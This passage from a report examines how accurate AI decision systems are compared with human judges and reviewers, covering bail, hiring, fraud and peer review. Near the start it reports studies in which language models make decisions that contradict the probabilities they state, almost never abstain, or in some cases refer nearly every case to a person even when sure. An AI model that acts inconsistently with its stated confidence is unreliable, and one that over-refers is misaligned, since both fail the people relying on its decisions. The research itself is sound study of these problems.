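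When the models answered directly, between a quarter and a half of their decisions contradicted the probability they gave in the same answer. The larger models were hardly better. Mentioning the costs also moved the probabilities by 16 to 24 percentage points beyond random variation, although the evidence was unchanged. Asking for step-by-step reasoning cut the contradictions to 5–8% for three models, but the smaller models' decisions still contradicted their probabilities much more often.

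Training on worked calculations reduced the share of cases in which the same three models misapplied the costs to less than 2% when the costs came in a familiar form, but the models did worse with unfamiliar forms. The researchers also tried leaving out one or both costs. When answering directly, untrained models correctly identified which costs were missing, if any, in only 11% to 43% of cases. Training raised this to at least 93% for five of the six models. A model that overlooks a missing cost may decide anyway, using a ratio nobody chose. The study measured only consistency, so a model could pass by acting consistently on a badly wrong probability.

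Larger models are more consistent. *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (Yamin, Tang and colleagues, 2026) found that the strongest models' decisions about diagnoses differed only slightly from what their stated probabilities implied. In the emergency-care tests by Yamin and colleagues, models were given a ratio for how much worse one error was than the other. GPT and DeepSeek models that reasoned before answering followed it closely across most of the range of ratios, while Claude Fable 5 moved in the right direction but not as far as instructed. Without a stated ratio, each model behaved as if it had one of its own, and these varied widely.

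Models seem worse at declining to decide. In *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) told ten models, including Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5-mini, that the penalty for a wrong answer would be up to 100 times the reward for a right one. The models almost never abstained, even on very hard questions. Many résumé screeners similarly chose between equally qualified candidates. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) found that Gemma 27B did abstain more when it was less confident, but gave its confidence only about two-thirds of the weight it should have.

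DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju found that models switched from referring most cases to deciding most of them at different levels of accuracy. GPT-5-mini switched at 53%, while two other models had thresholds above 100%, meaning they would refer most cases even if they were sure to be right. When a mistake was four times as bad as a referral, GPT-5-mini chose correctly between deciding and referring 65% of the time. Telling it how bad each was and letting it reason longer raised this to 87%.

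A safer design takes only the probability from the model and applies the cut-offs in ordinary software. When Wang and colleagues did this with the models' stated confidence, GPT-5-mini's average score on the hardest questions under high penalties rose from −0.54 to −0.09. The score stayed negative because the model was badly overconfident, so the organisation would need to check the probabilities against cases with known answers before relying on them.

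## Comparing AI systems with human judges

The people an AI system decides about are better off only if it makes fewer or less harmful mistakes than whatever it replaces. Any system whose scores correlate positively with the outcome does better than chance, but organisations rarely decide by chance. Without the system, a recruiter would read the applications, a judge would choose who waits for trial in jail, or an agency would pay the claim unchecked. A hiring screener with a validity of .30 would improve on a manager's unstructured interviews (.19) but do worse than structured ones (.42).

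Psychologists have compared experts with simple formulas since the 1920s, and the formulas have usually been at least as accurate. That research covers few systems like today's language models. In many fields, the experts' accuracy is also hard to measure, because their decisions determine which outcomes can be observed.

### Experts against formulas

In 1928 the sociologist Burgess published a study of 3,000 Illinois prisoners released on parole. He predicted whether each man would succeed by counting how many of 21 facts about him, such as his age and previous offences, were favourable. Three prison psychiatrists also made predictions. They were slightly better than the count at predicting who would succeed but much worse at predicting who would fail, according to *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures*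 (Grove and Meehl, 1996). The psychiatrists also left many cases undecided, while the count gave a prediction for every man.

Paul Meehl reviewed about 20 such comparisons in a 1954 book. He distinguished clinical prediction, in which an expert weighs the facts in their head, from statistical prediction, in which a formula or table combines them. The formula did at least as well as the experts in every study. Grove later led a search that found 136 studies, on subjects including medical diagnosis, bankruptcy and military training.

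| Result | Studies |
|---|---|
| Formula clearly more accurate | 64 |
| About equal | 64 |
| Expert clearly more accurate | 8 |

A clear difference meant roughly 10 percentage points, such as 60% of predictions correct against 50%. In most of the studies, the experts had all the information the formula used, and more. The eight studies that favoured experts had nothing obvious in common, and the experts' training and experience made little difference to how they compared with the formula.

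The formula was clearly more accurate than the human judges in fewer than half of the studies. Grove and Meehl argue that when the two are about equally accurate, the formula is the better choice because it usually costs less. The lower cost is a good reason for an organisation to use the formula, but equal accuracy gives the person being judged no better chance of a correct decision.

The evidence on hiring is more one-sided. *Mechanical Versus Clinical Data Combination in Selection and Admissions Decisions* (Kuncel, Klieger and colleagues, 2013) combined 25 samples from 17 studies. In each, experts and a formula used much the same information about the same kind of applicant, and the researchers correlated both sets of predictions with later results.

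| Outcome predicted | Formula | Expert judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Job performance | .44 | .28 |
| Promotion and advancement | .42 | .36 |
| Performance in training | .31 | .16 |
| College or university grades | .58 | .48 |
| Other academic results | .47 | .46 |

If half the applicants are suitable and half get in, a correlation of .44 means that 64.5% of decisions are correct, and one of .28 means that 59% are. The formula is more accurate, but more than a third of its decisions are still wrong. These correlations are not corrected for range restriction or for errors in the performance ratings, so they can't be compared directly with the corrected estimates for single selection methods.

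The formula did better than the experts in all nine samples that concerned job performance. In five of them, it only added up or averaged the applicant's scores with equal weight. The experts knew the jobs and the organisations, and some had more information about the applicant than the formula used. The formula's advantage was less secure for other outcomes, and it disappeared for two of the five outcomes studied when Kuncel and colleagues made the strictest allowance for formulas fitting chance patterns in their data.

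People can notice useful information even when they combine it badly. *Statistical Prediction versus Clinical Prediction* (Dawes, Faust and Meehl, 1993) describes a study in which pathologists rated biopsy slides from patients with Hodgkin's disease on nine features and then judged the overall severity. Their overall judgements had almost no relation to how long the patients lived, but a formula that combined their nine ratings modestly predicted survival.

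### Why formulas win, and when to overrule them

People give facts the wrong weights and apply even those weights inconsistently. A recruiter may count a career gap heavily against one applicant and hardly notice it in the next. In 1970 the psychologist Lewis Goldberg separated the two problems. He built a formula to imitate each of 29 clinicians who had judged from personality tests whether patients were psychotic or neurotic. Every formula was more accurate than the clinician it imitated. It kept the clinician's average weights, including the poor ones, but applied them consistently. Grove and Meehl report that researchers have found the same effect in 15 studies, although it is small.

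Practice doesn't seem to make human judges as accurate as formulas. In another of Goldberg's studies, judges learned immediately whether each of 861 judgements was right, but still did much worse than a formula that gave four scores equal weight.

This evidence supports formulas and may not extend to every AI system. Grove and Meehl counted a method as mechanical only if its predictions were exactly reproducible. A language model that gives the same CV different scores on different days doesn't meet that definition, and in this respect is more like the clinicians than the formulas that outperformed them. Grove and Meehl also warned that an interpretation isn't a statistical prediction just because a computer printed it. An employer could get closer to the mechanical method by having a language model record specific facts from each application and using a fixed formula to combine them.

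Meehl accepted that people should sometimes overrule a formula, and his example became known as the broken leg. A formula gives a professor an 84% chance of going to the cinema on Friday night, but someone then learns that he has broken his leg and is in a hip cast. Anyone should overrule the formula, because the cast is plain to see and everyone knows it would keep him from going. A parole board that makes an exception for a prisoner who seems remorseful, however, can't be sure that he is remorseful or that remorse would keep him out of trouble.

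Experts appear to see too many exceptions to formulas. Suppose an expert follows a formula in 900 cases out of 1,000 and overrules it in 100. If the expert is right in 60 of those 100, they will make 20 more correct decisions than the formula. Since experts hardly ever outperform formulas, their departures must be wrong at least as often as they are right. Grove and Meehl caution that many departures come from inconsistent weighting, so deliberate exceptions might still be worth making. In 1996 they knew of no study that had tested this, and they advised experts to overrule a formula rarely and only because of clear-cut facts.

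Experts can also predict better than a formula when they have information that the formula lacks. Dawes and colleagues mention a scoring system for intensive care that predicted less well than a specialist who had examined the patient and taken a history. A later version of the system did better than specialists' judgements of this kind. An AI system given only a CV may therefore do worse than a recruiter who has spoken to the applicant, but better than a recruiter who has read only the same CV.

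### The missing outcomes

To compare a person with an AI system, researchers need to know how each decision turned out, but an adverse decision often prevents them from finding out. An employer doesn't learn how rejected applicants would have performed, and a court doesn't learn whether a defendant it kept in jail would have returned for trial. If an AI system would have hired or released some of those people, the records don't show whether it would have been right.

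Filling the gap with the outcomes of similar people is risky. Suppose two defendants have the same charge and record, and a judge releases the one whose family has come to court and jails the other. If family support makes people more likely to return to court, the released defendant's good behaviour is a poor guide to what the jailed one would have done. A model trained only on released defendants would be too optimistic about people like the jailed one. The correction for range restriction doesn't solve this, because it relies on the scores that determined who was selected, and no one recorded whether the family was there.

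A researcher could instead ask an employer to hire a random sample of the people it would normally reject. That would give a clear answer, but few employers would pay for it, and few courts would release defendants at random. Economists found another method, which uses the fact that some judges are stricter than others.

### The New York bail study

*Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2017) examined more than half a million New York City cases from 2008 to 2013. In each, a judge decided soon after the arrest whether the defendant would wait for trial at home or in jail. New York law required judges to consider only the risk that the defendant would fail to return to court. The researchers trained a model to predict that risk from the charge, the defendant's record and similar facts.

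The method for handling the missing outcomes relied on cases reaching judges more or less at random, so that lenient and strict judges saw similar defendants. In an invented example, lenient judges release 90 of every 100 defendants, and 15 of the 90 fail to return. Strict judges release 80, of whom 12 fail to return. The strict judges therefore prevent three failures to return by jailing 10 more people for every 100 defendants.

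The researcher now takes the 90 people the lenient judges released, whose outcomes are all known, and has the model pick the 10 riskiest to jail. If six of those 10 in fact failed to return, nine failures remain among the other 80. That brings the number jailed to 20 in 100, the same as under the strict judges, who had 12 failures among the people they released. The numbers jailed must be equal because a judge who jails more people will see fewer failures among those released, even with no skill at telling defendants apart.

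On the real data, the model was better than the stricter judges at choosing which additional people to jail. In a simulation that replaced the judges' choices altogether, using the model could have reduced failures by up to about 25% while jailing the same share of defendants, or jailed about 42% fewer people without any increase in failures. The judges had released roughly half of the 1% of defendants whom the model rated riskiest. Mullainathan, who co-wrote the study, has since described judges as releasing many high-risk people while jailing low-risk ones.

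Kleinberg and colleagues also trained a model to predict the judges' decisions instead of the defendants' behaviour. They concluded that a key problem was that judges responded to noise as if it were a signal, which fits Goldberg's findings about clinicians.

The two headline figures are less certain than the comparison between judges. The leniency method can test only the effect of a model jailing more of the people whom lenient judges released. It can't show what people jailed by even the lenient judges would have done if released. To simulate replacing judges completely, the researchers had to estimate those outcomes from released defendants with similar records, which is the risky step described above. They tested how much their results depended on these estimates and still found large gains.

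Judges may also have had aims that the model ignored. A judge may have correctly predicted that a defendant was risky but released him anyway because jail would cost the defendant his job. The researchers still found gains when they checked several other aims, including preventing violent crime and avoiding racial disparities, but they couldn't check every aim. The study was a simulation, so no defendant went to jail or went free because of the model. Even if the model reduced failures by 25%, three-quarters of them would remain.

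Later work suggests that judges differ in how accurately they predict defendants' behaviour as well as in how strict they are. The economist Ashesh Rambachan estimates that at least 20% of judges in New York City make systematic mistakes in these predictions, according to Courthouse News' *Can algorithms help judges make decisions*.

### Agreement is not accuracy

Agreement with past human decisions can be a poor measure of an AI system's accuracy, though developers may report it when outcomes are missing. In Pennsylvania's parole system in the late 1970s, an interviewer saw each prisoner and made a recommendation to the parole board. The board's final decision matched the recommendation in all but one of 743 cases. That 99.9% agreement doesn't show how often the interviewers' recommendations were right.

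Researchers then followed the released prisoners for a year, and about a quarter of them failed on parole. The interviewers had rated each prisoner's prospects and risk of committing new crimes, but none of these ratings had a correlation above .06 with failure. Dawes and colleagues recount that a formula using only the type of offence, the number of convictions and recent breaches of prison rules had a correlation of .22. Software that copied the board perfectly would have been almost useless for predicting which prisoners would fail.

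An AI system's rate of agreement with human judges puts limits on its accuracy. Suppose recruiters are right about 60% of applicants and an AI system makes the same decision as they do 90% of the time. In the other 10% of cases, one is right and the other is wrong, so the system's accuracy must lie between 50% and 70%, but the agreement rate alone doesn't determine where in that range.

An early system for rejecting applicants unaided had the same weakness. Dawes studied admissions to a graduate psychology programme at the University of Oregon. He found that a formula based on grades and test scores could have screened out 55% of the applicants the admissions committee had considered and rejected, without screening out anyone it had accepted. Before relying on the formula, he tested it on the next year's applicants. He told his colleagues they would see only applicants who had passed it,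 but secretly included some who had failed it and had other strengths. His colleagues didn't notice, and rated none of these applicants highly enough to have a chance of admission. The department later published its formula, so applicants below the cut-off could avoid paying the application fee.

This was more careful and more open than most automated screening, and it showed that the rule would waste less of everyone's time. But it compared the rule with the committee, which was not very good at predicting who would succeed. In the data that Kuncel and colleagues use from Dawes's original study, the committee's ratings correlated only .19 with later success, although that figure comes from just 23 students. Some of the people rejected by both the rule and the committee would probably have done well.

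Training a system on human judgements can still be worthwhile, since Goldberg's formulas were based on clinicians' judgements and were more accurate than the clinicians. Only a check against outcomes can show whether a system is more accurate than the people whose judgements it was trained on.

### Two experiments with real applicants

In *Voice AI in Firms*, Jabarian and Henkel (2025) worked with a recruitment firm to test AI as an interviewer for entry-level customer service jobs in the Philippines. About 70,000 applicants who had passed a first screening were randomly assigned to a human interviewer, an AI voice agent or a choice between the two. In every group, human recruiters made the final decision, using the interview and a standardised test.

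Applicants interviewed by AI were 12% more likely to get an offer, although professional recruiters had expected the AI interviews to lead to worse results. The study's abstract, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *AI-led job interviews* (2025), also reports that 18% more applicants started work and 17% more were still there after 30 days.

The last two figures are shares of all applicants. Dividing one by the other shows that new employees were about as likely to stay for 30 days whichever kind of interview they had. The firm hired more people without an obvious fall in quality, and Empiricrafting's *Can an AI Interview You Better Than a Human?* also reports no significant difference in dismissals between the groups. Some suitable applicants had probably been missing out on jobs because human interviewers failed to draw out the information recruiters needed. However, staying for 30 days is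 a low standard of success, and the study did not directly measure how well people worked.

According to eWeek's *AI-interviewed Applicants are 12% More Likely to Get an Offer*, technical problems disrupted about 7% of the AI interviews, and recruiters took about twice as long to review them.

In a 2026 version of the paper, Jabarian and Henkel rightly describe the AI agents as a technology for collecting information. The experiment supports letting AI ask the questions but offers no evidence about letting it reject anyone.

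In *A Brave New World of Hiring*, Avery, Ip and colleagues (2026) tested AI as an assessor. They advertised three kinds of technology job in the United States, received 3,296 applications, and invited most applicants to record answers to five set questions. An AI tool that many large companies use scored the transcripts of 1,019 completed interviews, and four professional recruiters scored the recordings using the same criteria. The shortlists were simulated, and the study reports no hiring decisions by either the AI or the recruiters.

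The researchers made up for the missing outcomes by looking at what happened to applicants elsewhere. A year later, they found LinkedIn profiles for about 80% of them. The profiles showed who had moved on in their careers, including people this employer would not have chosen. The table shows how much the chance of each outcome rose when an applicant's score was one standard deviation higher.

| Outcome after a year | AI score | Recruiters' score | Variation explained by AI | Variation explained by recruiters |
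|---|---|---|---|---|
| New job or role | +7.2 points | +3.9 points | 2.0% | 0.6% |
| In work, if unemployed before | +7.9 points | +1.2 points | 2.5% | 0.1% |
| Senior position | +6.1 points | −1.2 points | 1.4% | 0.1% |

The AI did better on all three, although it had only the words while the recruiters could also see or hear the applicant. Its developers had trained it on more than 125,000 interviews rated by human experts, so it may be another model that surpassed the kind of people it learned from. Avery and colleagues found signs of familiar human problems in the recruiters' scores. Scores for later answers stayed very close to the score for the first, with correlations above .80, compared with about .5 for the AI. The recruiters' scores also drifted over the working day and predicted less well as it went on.

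But both sets of predictions were poor. For a new job or role, the AI's 2.0% corresponds to a correlation of about .14 and the recruiters' 0.6% to about .08. The evidence that the AI was better is also weaker than it looks in the table. When the researchers put both scores into one model, the gap passed only a lenient test of statistical significance for each of the first two outcomes, the ones they had registered in advance.

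Getting a new job is also an imperfect measure of doing one well, because it partly depends on what other employers look for, and some of them may use similar software. The comparison leaves out many applicants, because only 40% of those invited to a recorded interview completed it. In a control group asked only to confirm its interest, 85% did so. An employer that adopted the tool could score applicants more accurately but lose good ones who don't complete the interview.

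### If people predict no better

Weak prediction alone is no reason to prefer a human judge to an AI system. Selection methods leave most of the variation in job performance unexplained, and critics can argue that no system should reject people on such weak evidence. But the research largely supports the view that human selectors predict no better. When 1,000 people apply for 50 jobs, most must be rejected, and a recruiter who predicts performance less accurately than the system would make more mistakes.

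However, the reply compares only two ways of rejecting people, and the employer may have others. If neither the recruiter nor the software can tell from CVs which applicants are better, the employer could add a work sample, read more applications in full or draw lots among those who meet the requirements. A selector with a validity of .06, the figure for Pennsylvania's parole interviewers, is hardly more accurate than a lottery, which would cost almost nothing.

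The argument that an AI system only has to do as well as the people it replaces is also much weaker when the decision-maker can decline to rule against anyone. A benefits agency that can't tell whether a claimant is dishonest doesn't have to accuse them. Michigan later reversed 44% of the fraud findings that its computer had started and its investigators had completed. An AI system with the same record would have been as accurate as the people it replaced, but still too inaccurate to accuse anyone. In such cases the system has to do better than people and also meet the accuracy threshold set by the harm of each kind of error.

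An organisation that defends its AI system by comparing it with human judges needs its own evidence. Grove and Meehl's 136 studies make it likely that a good formula will match a given group of experts, but they don't show that a particular vendor's product will. Many employers have never measured how well their recruiters screen CVs, so they can't know whether the software is an improvement. Kuncel and colleagues' results suggest that employers could also compare the AI system with a simple sum of a few relevant scores, which is easy to do. If the sum does as well, the employer has little reason to use a method that is harder to check.

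### Which human sets the bar

People differ in skill, so "as good as a human" can mean several things. For a person whose case goes to a randomly chosen judge or recruiter, average human accuracy is a reasonable standard, because it gives their chance of a correct decision before they know who will decide. But if a fifth of judges make systematic mistakes, a system could beat the average by improving on those judges while doing worse than many of the others. A court might then gain more by retraining the weakest judges or giving them the system's predictions than by letting the system decide alone.

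A requirement that the system beat the best human is hard to apply, because the best human is hard to identify. Suppose five recruiters are each right 60% of the time, and their employer checks 100 decisions by each. Through luck alone, the top scorer will typically get about 66 right. The employer would have to test that person again on new cases before using them as a standard. Grove and Meehl make a similar point about clinicians. In their illustration, the best clinician in each study roughly equals the formula, and only one or two in 100 beat it. An outstanding recruiter also can't read 10,000 applications, so most applicants wouldn't benefit from their skill.

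The fairest comparison is usually with the person who would decide if the organisation didn't use AI. That may be a tired recruiter with a minute for each CV, so the system should not be compared with an imaginary expert who has an hour. The recruiters in Avery and colleagues' study scored recorded answers for a fixed wage, so even they may be a poor guide to how a manager would judge someone joining their own team.

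An organisation could exploit this standard by cutting its staff until those left had no time to read the files, and then showing that software was more accurate than they were. A fair test would give people the time and information the job reasonably requires, and have them judge the same cases as the AI system and make the same number of adverse decisions. If an organisation can't give every case that much time, it should say so and publish results both for people working under normal conditions and for people with enough time.

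The test also has to be large enough. Kuncel and colleagues' figures imply a difference between 59% and 64.5% of decisions correct. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference, an employer would need to check about 1,200 decisions by the AI system and another 1,200 by human judges, if the two judged different people. Few employers hire that many people for one job, and even those that do would lack outcomes for everyone they rejected.

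## Whether a human reviewer adds accuracy

Many organisations that could let an AI system decide unaided instead give its recommendation to a person, who makes the decision. These decisions will be more accurate than the AI system's own only if the person can tell which recommendations to follow and which to ignore.

### People with AI advice

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combines 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured how well people did alone, how well an AI system did alone, and how well people did with the AI. The table gives the average differences as Hedges' g, roughly the difference in performance in standard deviations.

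| Performance of people with AI | Difference |
|---|---|
| Compared with people alone | +0.64 |
| Compared with the better of people alone and AI alone | −0.23 |
| The same, in tasks that involved choosing between set options | −0.27 |
| The same, where the AI alone was better than people | −0.54 |
| The same, where people alone were better than the AI | +0.46 |

AI advice usually improved people's decisions. On average, though, people with AI advice did worse than the people or the AI alone, whichever was more accurate.

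One research team gave people the same kind of AI advice on different tasks. When judging fake hotel reviews, the AI was right 73% of the time, people alone 55%, and people with AI advice 69%. When classifying photographs of birds, the AI was again right 73% of the time, but people alone were right 81% of the time, and 90% with advice. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI. If so, a reviewer adds the most accuracy on tasks where people outperform the AI, and an organisation would be unlikely to consider letting the AI decide alone on those tasks.

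Showing people the AI's confidence or an explanation of its answer made no significant difference on average. Results varied widely between experiments, and all the AI systems date from mid-2023 or earlier. Where AI has since overtaken people, the −0.54 is probably a better guide than the overall average.

### Counting the same evidence twice

People can misuse advice even when they know exactly how accurate the AI is. Suppose 10% of claims are fraudulent, and a caseworker sees bank records of a kind that is four times as common among dishonest claimants as among honest ones. The probability of fraud rises to 31%. The AI then flags the claim because of the same records. A caseworker who treats the flag as separate evidence of equal strength will put the probability at 64%, although the flag adds no new information.

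This mistake is called correlation neglect. Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026), in *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration*, work out its consequences in a mathematical model. A person and an AI system each estimate an unknown quantity by averaging the clues they have. More clues make an estimate more precise, and precision here means 1 divided by the variance of the error. The overlap is the share of the AI's clues that the person already has. If B, P and A are the precision of general background knowledge, of the person's clues and of the AI's clues, the expected squared errors are:

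AI alone: 1 / (B + A)

person with AI: 1/T + 2 × overlap × A / T², where T = B + P + A

The last term is the penalty for overlap. It reflects both how little the AI adds to what the person knows and how much the person double-counts. It applies only to the person with AI, so the more the clues overlap, the less precise the AI must be to do better alone. The automation threshold is the precision at which the AI does better than both the person alone and the person with AI. The table gives the threshold when B and P are equal.

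| Share of the AI's clues that the person already has | Precision at which the AI alone is best, compared with the person's |
|---|---|
| 10% | 5.7 times |
| 25% | 2.6 times |
| 50% | 1.4 times |
| 75% or more | Equal |

A recruiter who reads the same CV as the software is near the bottom of this table, while one who has also interviewed the applicant may be near the top. When the person and the AI share much of their information, weak advice can make the person less accurate than they would be alone. If the person already knows two-thirds of the AI's clues, the AI must be at least two-thirds as precise as the person before its advice helps.

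In the model, a person who allowed correctly for the overlap would never do worse with the AI than the AI does alone. The threshold exists only because people combine the evidence badly. Amin and colleagues expect that better training, or screens that separate new information from old, would raise the threshold. The model is theoretical and covers only one mistake, and nobody has yet measured the overlap in real workplaces. The model also deals with estimates of a quantity, so its thresholds don't translate directly into percentages of correct yes-or-no decisions.

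A reviewer with different information can be very valuable, especially when a condition is rare. In an example from the same paper, one patient in 1,000 has a disease, and a doctor and an AI system each detect 70% of cases and wrongly flag 1% of healthy people. A patient flagged by either one has a 6.5% chance of having the disease. If both flag the patient and their mistakes are independent, the chance is 83%.

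### Judging separately and breaking ties

Hiding the AI's answer from the person is one way to keep the two judgements independent. In *Beyond AI advice*, Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026) tested a design in which a person and an AI system judge each case separately. If they agree, their answer stands; otherwise, a second person decides.

They simulated the design with decisions from ten earlier datasets, on subjects such as skin cancer, colonoscopies, false headlines and rearrest. It was more accurate than giving people AI advice in all ten, by 4.45 percentage points when pooled. The difference came from how each method settled disagreements:

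| Who was right at first | Right in the end with AI advice | Right in the end with a second person |
|---|---|---|
| The AI, not the person | 34% | 71% |
| The person, not the AI | 80% | 47% |

People given advice mostly kept their first answer, whether or not it was right. This protected them from bad advice, but they ignored more good advice than bad because the AI was right 77% of the time. In this reanalysis, the second person, whose answer broke the tie, had judged the case alone and didn't know their answer would be used that way. People who did know might behave differently.

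Whether the design also beats the AI alone depends on how accurate each side is. Suppose each person is right with probability h and the AI with probability m, and all their errors are independent. The final answer is right if the first person and the AI are both right, or if only one of them is and the second person agrees with that one:

accuracy = hm + h(1 − m)h + (1 − h)mh = h² + 2h(1 − h)m

The AI alone is more accurate when m is greater than this, which rearranges to:

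m > h² / (h² + (1 − h)²)

If people are right 70% of the time, the threshold is 0.49 / 0.58, or about 84%. The table shows 1,000 cases on each side of it.

| | AI right 80% of the time | AI right 90% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| First person and AI both right | 560 | 630 |
| First person and AI both wrong | 60 | 30 |
| They disagree | 380 | 340 |
| Disagreements that the second person settles correctly | 266 | 238 |
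| Correct decisions with tie-breaking | 826 | 868 |
| Correct decisions by the AI alone | 800 | 900 |

The less accurate AI is right in only 240 of the 380 disputed cases, so the second person is a better judge of them. The more accurate AI is right in 270 of 340, and asking a second person replaces some of those correct answers with wrong ones.

The threshold is well above the accuracy of one person because it takes two people to overrule the AI. It rises from 69% when people are right 60% of the time to 94% when they are right 80% of the time. If half the applicants for a job are suitable and half are hired, interviewers using a structured format judge 64% of applicants correctly on average, which would put the threshold at 76%. Even the composite of six selection methods reaches only 71%, so on these assumptions an AI screener would have to be more accurate than any established procedure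 before it should decide alone.

### What correlated errors change

A person's errors are rarely independent of an AI's. In the ten datasets, the second person was right 71% of the time when the AI was right but only 47% of the time when it was wrong, which suggests that some cases are hard for both people and AI.

If the AI and the first person make the same mistake, they agree, so no one else looks at the case. In the example with an 80% accurate AI, suppose both were wrong in 120 cases instead of 60, while each one's overall accuracy stayed the same. Even if the second person were still right in 70% of the disputed cases, the design's accuracy would fall from 82.6% to 80.2%, almost the same as the AI's 80%.

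Accuracy also falls when the two people think alike. If their errors are independent of the AI's but the second person repeats the first person's answer in a quarter of cases, combined accuracy drops to 79.5%, which is lower than the AI's accuracy on its own. The 84% threshold is therefore too high for most real teams.

Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026) varied both kinds of correlation in a companion paper, *The hybrid confirmation tree*. When both correlations were high, tie-breaking never beat both the AI alone and a majority vote of three people, whatever the AI's accuracy. On six real datasets, tie-breaking was 2.3 to 10.4 percentage points more accurate than the majority vote and needed 28% to 44% fewer human judgements. But it was less accurate than the AI alone on all six, including the rearrest data, where the AI was only slightly better than people.

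An organisation might still choose the design when one kind of error is much worse than the other. With a cut-off so high that the AI hardly ever flags anyone, almost every adverse decision needs two people to agree. With a very low cut-off, one person's flag is usually enough. A benefits agency would probably want the high cut-off for refusing claims, and a cancer clinic the low one for ordering further tests.

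Using a second person to break ties takes more staff time than using a single reviewer. In the ten datasets of *Beyond AI advice*, the second person had to settle between 22% and 49% of cases. The choice of that person matters. When the first person was among the weakest third, having someone from the strongest third break ties was 17 points more accurate than giving the first person AI advice. An employer with one excellent recruiter could reserve them for the disputed applications.

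### A few questions for people to answer

A person can also judge only the parts of a case that the AI handles badly. Tan, Sagan and colleagues (2026) tested this in *When Should Humans Step In?* on 3,408 papers submitted to the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2019 and 2021.

GPT-5-mini performed very poorly alone, recommending acceptance for 2,166 (96%) of the 2,246 papers that the conference had rejected. The researchers then divided the review into ten aspects, such as clarity and originality, and had the model score each one. They used these scores, with or without human judgements, to predict the average score each paper had received from its reviewers on a ten-point scale.

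| Basis of the prediction | Average error in points |
|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini's own overall score | 1.87 |
| A statistical model using its judgements of the ten aspects | 0.70 |
| The same, plus human judgements of three aspects | 0.48 |
| Human judgements of all ten aspects | 0.48 |

Most of the improvement came from correcting the AI's scores with data from past papers, which required no human work on the new papers. The rest came from adding human judgements of three aspects.

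The researchers had people judge the aspects of each paper that mattered to the final score and on which the AI's judgements did not rise and fall with human ones. If an AI rates every paper's clarity two points too high, software can subtract the two points, but a person is needed if it gives almost every paper the same mark for originality. They chose the same three aspects for every paper: whether the evidence supported the claims, originality, and significance. Sending people the aspects on which they were most likely to disagree with the AI worked much less well.

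These results are probably optimistic. An LLM extracted the human judgements from old reviews, so no reviewer actually answered the selected questions, and the same people who wrote those reviews gave the scores the researchers were predicting. When the researchers used one reviewer's judgements to predict the other reviewers' scores, two aspects still closed 86% to 94% of the gap between using the AI alone and adding all ten human judgements. But those scores are still opinions, and reviewers can be wrong about a paper.

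The method also overlooks problems that are serious but rare. It never selected ethics, because fewer than 4% of reviews mentioned it. Tan and colleagues recommend that organisations always have a person check for such problems, and they oppose using the predictions to accept or reject papers automatically.

Other organisations could borrow the idea. In Michigan, requiring investigators to find out from fresh evidence whether a claimant had meant to deceive would have added more accuracy than having them reapply the software's rules.

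### The case against relying on oversight

Governments often treat a human reviewer as the safeguard that makes an AI system acceptable, and some laws require one. Green (2022) examined 41 such policies in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* and argues that little evidence supports them. People tend to defer to automated advice, even after training, and when they overrule it, they often make the decision worse. Police in London judged three times as many facial recognition matches to be correct as actually were. Judges in several parts of the United States often jailed defendants whom an algorithm had recommended releasing.

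Green sees a basic contradiction in human review. An agency adopts an algorithm because it predicts better than the agency's staff, then asks the same staff to spot the algorithm's mistakes, which is harder than making the prediction themselves.

Green also argues that oversight does harm by making a bad system look safe. After Detroit's police wrongly arrested a man because of a false facial recognition match, the police chief and the companies behind the system blamed the officers who had used it. Yet the chief had admitted the system was wrong 96% of the time. If an agency trusts a system only because people will often overrule it, Green thinks the agency should improve the system or stop using it.

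The evidence since 2022 supports much of this, but people are not always bad reviewers. They improved on the AI in the bird experiment, and in the ten datasets they usually kept a correct answer when the AI contradicted it. Green's proposal doesn't depend on the claim that people always review badly. He wants agencies to justify each system in writing, show evidence that the planned oversight works, and obtain public approval before using the system. He doesn't conclude that algorithms should decide alone, and a reviewer's failure to add accuracy doesn't show that the AI is accurate enough to do so.

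### Other reasons to involve a person

Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023), in *Humans in the Loop*, agree that legislators often add a person carelessly, a mistake they call the "MABA-MABA trap", after old lists of what "men are better at" and "machines are better at". Legislators see a weakness in the machine, add a person who lacks it, and expect the strengths of both. But the combination creates new problems, such as people having to stay alert while a machine does nearly all the work.

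Michigan reversed 93% of the first batch of fraud findings decided by computer and 44% of those that went to investigators. Crootof and colleagues use these rates to show that people can correct errors, but the two groups of cases may have been different from the start.

Correcting errors is only one of the jobs a human reviewer may have. The reviewer may also take over when the system breaks down, give reasons that the affected person can understand and challenge, or be accountable for the result. A reviewer may be included because some people find it degrading to have a machine judge them on a serious matter, however accurate it is. A reviewer can also slow decisions down on purpose, or keep a job that automation would have removed.

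An accuracy test can measure how many errors a reviewer adds, but not how well the reviewer does these jobs. If an AI system is right 90% of the time alone and 87% with a reviewer, the reviewer adds 30 wrong decisions per 1,000, and the organisation has to decide whether the other benefits are worth that. It may be able to avoid these errors, because someone can explain a decision or shut down a faulty system without reviewing every case. It is harder to answer the objection to being judged by a machine this way, because that objection is about who makes the decision.

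It is fair to hold a person responsible only if that person can affect the outcome. Crootof and colleagues borrow the term "moral crumple zone" for an operator who takes the blame and so protects the system and the people who designed or bought it. They think it can be fair to hold reviewers responsible if those reviewers have the authority, information, judgement and time to make the final decision. A hiring manager who has a few seconds for each rejected file has the authority but not enough time.

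## Accuracy bars set for medical AI and essay scoring

Some organisations have set standards in advance that an AI system must meet before it may work without a reviewer, and these standards differ widely. An AI eye test had to meet numerical goals in a clinical trial, while an AI system that renews prescriptions in Utah can move to working without a reviewer under a contract that sets no pass mark.

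### The IDx-DR trial

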